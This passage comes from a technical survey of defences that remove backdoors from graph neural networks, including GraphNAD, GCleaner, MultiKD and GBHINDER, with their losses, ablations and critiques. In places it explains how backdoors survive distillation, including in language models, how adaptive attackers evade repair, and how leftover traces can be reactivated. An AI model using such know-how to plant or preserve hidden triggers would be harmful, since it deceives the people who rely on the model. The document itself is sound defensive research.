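where $T(x)$ and $S(x)$ are the two models' outputs and $D$ measures how far apart they are. A common choice for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_c T_c \log (T_c / S_c)$, which sums over the classes. If the teacher gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.085. It is zero when they agree.

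A backdoored teacher can pass its backdoor to the student if the distillation inputs contain triggers, because the student then copies the teacher's answers to them. Transfer is less certain when the inputs are clean. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that ordinary backdoors in language models don't reliably survive distillation, but that an attacker who anticipates the distillation data can build one that does. A student can also learn a backdoor from a clean teacher, as Ma (2025) showed in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* by poisoning only the distillation images.

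In model repair, the student starts out as the backdoored model, and its teacher is usually a copy of that model fine-tuned on a few clean graphs. The two give nearly identical outputs on clean graphs, so the distillation loss is close to zero from the start and training changes the student little.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues try to enlarge the difference by comparing hidden layers as well as outputs. Their method, GraphNAD, computes an attention map for each layer. A node's value on the map is the sum of its squared activations, multiplied by the ratio of its edge count to that of the best-connected node. Squaring increases the contrast between nodes. For example, two equally connected nodes with activations of (3, 0) and (1, 1) have plain sums of 3 and 2, but sums of squares of 9 and 2. A second loss compares how the representations change from layer to layer.

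In an ablation, the attack success rate was 38.7% after training with neither loss, 3.6% with the attention loss alone, and 0.6% with both. The method did less well against an attacker who trained GTA to imitate a clean model's attention maps. It kept attack success below 8%, but clean accuracy fell from 75.8% to 65.8% on PROTEINS and from 78.2% to 66.0% on COLLAB, a set of research collaboration networks. Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe these drops in accuracy as minimal.

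Distillation can also work without labels. In *GDetox*, Sui, Zhang and colleagues use it to repair graph encoders, which turn graphs into vectors for other models to use. They first strengthen the teacher with contrastive learning, because a backdoored teacher can also weaken the features that the student should keep. They report an attack success rate of about 4% after repair.

### GCleaner

Backdoor unlearning trains a model to stop responding to a trigger while keeping the rest of what it has learned. It is easiest when the defender has examples of the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), for instance, fine-tunes a model on triggered data and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Usually the defender has never seen the trigger and must first find something that works like it.

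GCleaner, from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *No Matter What You Do*, does this for graph classification. It relies on the fact that a trigger makes different graphs look alike to a backdoored model. In their measurements, the average cosine similarity between the model's outputs for different graphs was 0.42–0.50 without triggers and 0.79–0.91 with them. The method has four steps:

1. Run GNNExplainer on a few clean graphs to find each graph's least important nodes.
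2. Replace those nodes with a small subgraph from a trainable generator. Adjust the generator until the altered graphs all produce similar outputs.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the backdoored model on the clean graphs and freeze it as the teacher.
4. Train the original model, as the student, to ignore the recovered trigger.

Step 2 puts the candidate trigger on unimportant nodes so that it has to outweigh the important ones, as a real trigger does. The generator should minimise

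$$\sum_{p,q} \max\big(0,\ \tau - \cos(F(G'_p), F(G'_q))\big)$$

where $F$ is the backdoored model, $G'_p$ and $G'_q$ are two graphs with the candidate trigger, and $\tau$ is the similarity to aim for. The published formula gives the cosine the opposite sign, which would push the outputs apart, so this is probably a misprint. The search doesn't use the target class, so the defender doesn't have to know it.

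The main loss in step 4 is

$$\lVert S(G') - S(G) \rVert^2 + \lVert S(G) - T(G) \rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the trigger changes the student's output. If the student's class scores are (2, 0) for a clean graph and (−1, 4) for the same graph with the trigger, the term is 9 + 16 = 25. The second term keeps the student's outputs on clean graphs close to the teacher's. The teacher may still have the backdoor, but it receives only clean graphs, so its outputs never include the behaviour that training is meant to remove from the student.

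A third term uses Grad-CAM, which scores nodes by combining their activations with the gradient of the predicted class's score. At every layer, the term penalises differences between the student's node scores with and without the trigger. This is meant to confine the unlearning to the backdoor.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested GCleaner on four datasets against random subgraphs, GTA, Motif-Backdoor and an attack that uses an explainer to place its trigger. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 77–100% of the time. GCleaner reduced this to 0–6.9% when given a clean set of 3% of the data. With 1%, about 12 graphs for Bitcoin and 50 for COLLAB, the rate was still below 10%.

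Both uses of explanations helped. On the AIDS dataset, placing the candidate trigger at random left attack success rates of 15–31%, compared with 2–7% using positions from GNNExplainer. Removing the Grad-CAM term left rates of 5–18%. But GCleaner probably doesn't recover the attacker's actual trigger. For three of the four attacks, the randomly placed triggers affected the model's features more like the original trigger did, yet unlearning them worked less well.

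### Does the purified model still recognise the target class?

A model that never predicts the target class has an attack success rate of zero. On the Bitcoin data, such a model would be 72% accurate, because 845 of the 1,174 graphs belong to the non-target class. GCleaner's purified models were 67–68% accurate, and the backdoored ones 68–70%. The Bitcoin results therefore don't show that the purified models can still identify graphs in the target class. The AIDS data is a better test because four-fifths of its graphs are in the target class, and accuracy on AIDS stayed at about 95%. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also checked each class separately and found that accuracy on the target class fell, though less with the Grad-CAM term.

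The problem should be worse when the trigger consists of features that the task needs. Suppose a chemical group is real evidence that a molecule is mutagenic, and an attacker also uses it as the trigger. The first term of the loss trains the student to give the same answer with and without the group, which is wrong for genuine molecules. The second term can correct this only if the few clean graphs include such molecules. DPGBA's triggers moved a third of Cora's nodes into the target class even in a clean model, so the search could also mistake ordinary evidence for a trigger. GCleaner's tests do not cover distribution-matched triggers or the purification of a model without a backdoor.

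An attacker can also try to defeat GCleaner's search by training the model to give dissimilar outputs for triggered graphs. On the AIDS dataset, this attack could not achieve both a high success rate and good clean accuracy. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that GCleaner finds only a general disturbance under this attack, and that making the model forget it doesn't completely remove the backdoor.

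GCleaner and GraphNAD both need some graphs to run, but the graphs don't have to come from the original task. When the defender used GCleaner to repair the AIDS model with graphs from NCI1 or COLLAB, attack success was 9–13% and clean accuracy was 2–8 points lower than with AIDS graphs. GraphNAD had a similar trade-off with NCI1 graphs, leaving one attack with 18% success and reducing accuracy under another to 82%.

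### MultiKD

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *MULTIKD*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, repair a federated model on the server in every round. The server averages the clients' models as usual, then treats the average as the student and all the uploaded models as teachers. It trains the student on a small set of labelled clean graphs to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{sup} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{att} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{rel}$$

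$\mathcal{L}_{sup}$ is the ordinary classification loss. $\mathcal{L}_{att}$ is the average squared distance between the student's attention maps and each teacher's, after standardising the maps. $\mathcal{L}_{rel}$ is the corresponding distance for tables of cosine similarities between each model's layers. The student becomes the next global model.

The server does not try to exclude malicious teachers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that backdoored models behave normally on clean graphs, so their attention maps on those graphs are still useful. But if those maps are normal, matching them gives the student little information about the backdoor. Averaging squared distances also gives a malicious teacher as much influence as an honest one. If three teachers have values of 1, 2 and 6 at one node, the student's best value is their mean, 3, as in plain averaging.

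In the tests, five of ten clients took part in each round, and the server held 5% of the test data. With the method in place, attacks using random subgraphs, UGBA, Motif-Backdoor or the fitted triggers of Yang and colleagues succeeded 0.1–8.6% of the time. Without a defence, UGBA succeeded 74–99% of the time. When client data was non-IID, attack success stayed below 10%, but clean accuracy fell by up to 6.3 points.

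The two distillation losses work much better together than alone. On PROTEINS, attack success was 42.6% with attention maps only, 14.1% with layer relations only, and 0.5% with both. However, the ablation has no version with the classification loss alone, so it doesn't show how much ordinary fine-tuning contributes.

The hardest case for MultiKD is when most teachers have the backdoor. This could happen even with a single attacker, because honest clients start from the global model and, as the 200 clean rounds showed, local training may not remove its backdoor. Zhang, Wang and colleagues vary the amount of poisoned data but not the number of malicious clients, and they test no adaptive attack. MultiKD also makes the strong assumption that the server has clean data, which Dao and colleagues criticised in other defences.

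### GBHINDER

GBHINDER, from Zhu and colleagues, gives the job to the clients. The server only averages, so the method is compatible with secure aggregation. Each honest client keeps its previous local model as a reference, which the paper calls an anchor. A client that joins for the first time trains an anchor from scratch on its own data. In each round:

1. The client downloads the global model and trains it on its own graphs.
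2. An alignment loss compares attention maps between the anchor and the model in training. These maps give more weight to a layer's most active channels.
3. A second loss makes connected nodes have similar representations.
4. After each pass through the data, the client moves the anchor some way towards the current model.
5. The client uploads its model and keeps a copy as the next anchor.

Step 2 compares each layer of the anchor with the next deeper layer of the new model. Zhu and colleagues reason that message passing strengthens a trigger's effect from layer to layer, and that shallow features can limit it. On NCI1, matching layers one step apart left an attack success rate of 6.5%, compared with 17.4% when matching layers at the same depth. Matching layers three steps apart left an attack success rate of 47.7% and cut accuracy to 57.6%.

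Step 4 uses the update

$$h \leftarrow a h + (1-a) w, \qquad a = 0.9\,\big(1 - e^{-10\delta}\big)$$

where $h$ is the anchor, $w$ is the current model, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's view of a randomly altered graph differs from the anchor's view of the original. A stable model with $\delta$ = 0.01 gives $a$ = 0.09, so the anchor is almost replaced. With $\delta$ = 0.3, $a$ is 0.86 and the anchor changes slowly.

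This adjustment matters most on non-IID data, where a client's own history is a biased reference. On strongly skewed data (Dirichlet α = 0.5), removing the adjustment raised attack success from 9.1% to 41.7% and lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 62.5%.

The anchor is not fully independent. Because $a$ never exceeds 0.9, the old anchor contributes at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, after the default ten passes. The client's uploaded model then becomes the next anchor, whether or not it is clean. Honest clients' models had low attack success rates in the tests, so this may not matter while purification works. If purification fails once, the next round starts from a poisoned anchor, a case Zhu and colleagues don't test directly.

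With 20% of clients malicious, GBHINDER held the success rates of four attacks to 2.4–9.8% on four graph classification datasets. One of the attacks, NI-GDBA, poisons no training data, so at least part of the benefit must come from making the model less sensitive to disturbances rather than from removing a backdoor.

GBHINDER, unlike GCleaner and MultiKD, was tested against DPGBA. It reduced that attack's success rate from 93.5% to 9.5% without lowering clean accuracy. UGBA fell to 2.7% and GTA, which doesn't hide its features, only to 12.4%, so matching the trigger to normal data did not make the backdoor consistently harder to remove. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that such a trigger still needs unusual activity inside the network, which the alignment loss captures. But honest clients train on graphs without triggers, so that activity never appears in their training. Perhaps the losses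 restrict the network so much that it has less room for any backdoor. DPGBA's triggers also resemble typical nodes, which are not necessarily the evidence that a correct prediction depends on.

An adaptive version of UGBA that included the alignment loss still succeeded against the defence 18.6% of the time on D&D and 12.3% on NCI1. Adding this loss also weakened the attack itself, which succeeded 38–69% of the time with no defence.

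### Attackers who return every round

GCleaner repairs a finished model once. In federated learning, malicious clients can restore the backdoor in the next round, so it matters whether purification happens before or after averaging.

As a rough illustration, suppose the backdoor's strength is a number that averages like a weight and equals 1 in a malicious client's model. Suppose also that a fifth of the clients in each round are malicious, and that every honest client removes 90% of the backdoor's strength from the model it downloads. The global model then settles at a strength of 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.22. With half the clients malicious, it settles at 0.53. If the server instead removes 90% after averaging and the clients remove nothing, the strength settles at 0.02 when a fifth of the clients are malicious. Attack success may not rise in proportion to strength, so a backdoor with a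 strength of 0.22 could still be too weak to activate.

This fits Zhu and colleagues' results. As the share of malicious clients rose towards 50%, the global model became less well protected, but attack success rates on honest clients' own models stayed low before averaging. A bank that takes part in training could therefore use its own purified copy, while a customer who receives only the final global model gets the averaged version with the backdoor still in it. MultiKD cleans the averaged model, but only if the server has suitable data.

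### Costs and comparisons

The accuracy figures below are changes in percentage points.

| Method | Clean data | Change in clean accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCleaner | 1–3%, held by the defender | −2.7 to +1.0 compared with the backdoored model | 20 passes to find a trigger and up to 30 to unlearn it, once |
| MultiKD | 5% of the test data, held by the server | −3.7 to +11.2 compared with the backdoored model | 10 passes on the server in every round |
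| GBHINDER | Each client's own training data | −2.7 to +0.6 compared with ordinary training, with no attack | 8–20 times the client's normal training time |

GBHINDER can run faster by sampling less of the data. At a 5% sampling rate, it took about four times as long as normal training, and 18–22% of GTA's attacks still succeeded. The GCleaner and MultiKD papers don't report running times.

Purification can appear to improve a model that was undertrained, so MultiKD's gain of 11.2 points doesn't mean that purification improves a healthy model. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) demonstrates this effect in image experiments. Xu, Xu and Zhu applied the same defences to twin models trained with too few poisoned images to create a backdoor. Fine-tuning lowered the twins' accuracy by 0.13 points and a method called I-BAU lowered it by 5.70, so part of the usual accuracy loss has nothing to do with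 removing a backdoor. When the original training had never lowered its learning rate, fine-tuning methods appeared to improve accuracy because the model was still undertrained. Correcting the learning rate setting turned an average gain of 1.84 points into a loss of 0.78. Of the three graph methods, only GBHINDER has a comparable test on unattacked models.

The comparisons with rival defences also need caution. Jiale Zhang, Chengcheng Zhu and Bosen Rao worked on GCleaner, GraphNAD, MultiKD and GBHINDER, so these results are not independent. The MultiKD and GBHINDER papers also share many baseline figures to the second decimal place, although their default networks differ. FedTGE's results of 73.66% accuracy and 72.91% attack success on PROTEINS appear under UGBA in one paper and NI-GDBA in the other. For Yang and colleagues' attack on AIDS, both papers give an undefended accuracy of 99.11%,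 but one gives an attack success rate of 44.62% and the other 84.62%. Some of these entries are probably copying errors.

A low attack success rate may also be temporary. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that purified models can keep traces of the backdoor, which an attacker can reactivate by tuning the model further or, in some cases, just by querying it. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) still treats this as an unsolved weakness of existing repairs. Someone defending a graph neural network could test for leftover traces by training the purified model and a clean one on the same few triggered graphs. If the purified model learned the backdoor much faster, the repair had suppressed the backdoor without removing it.
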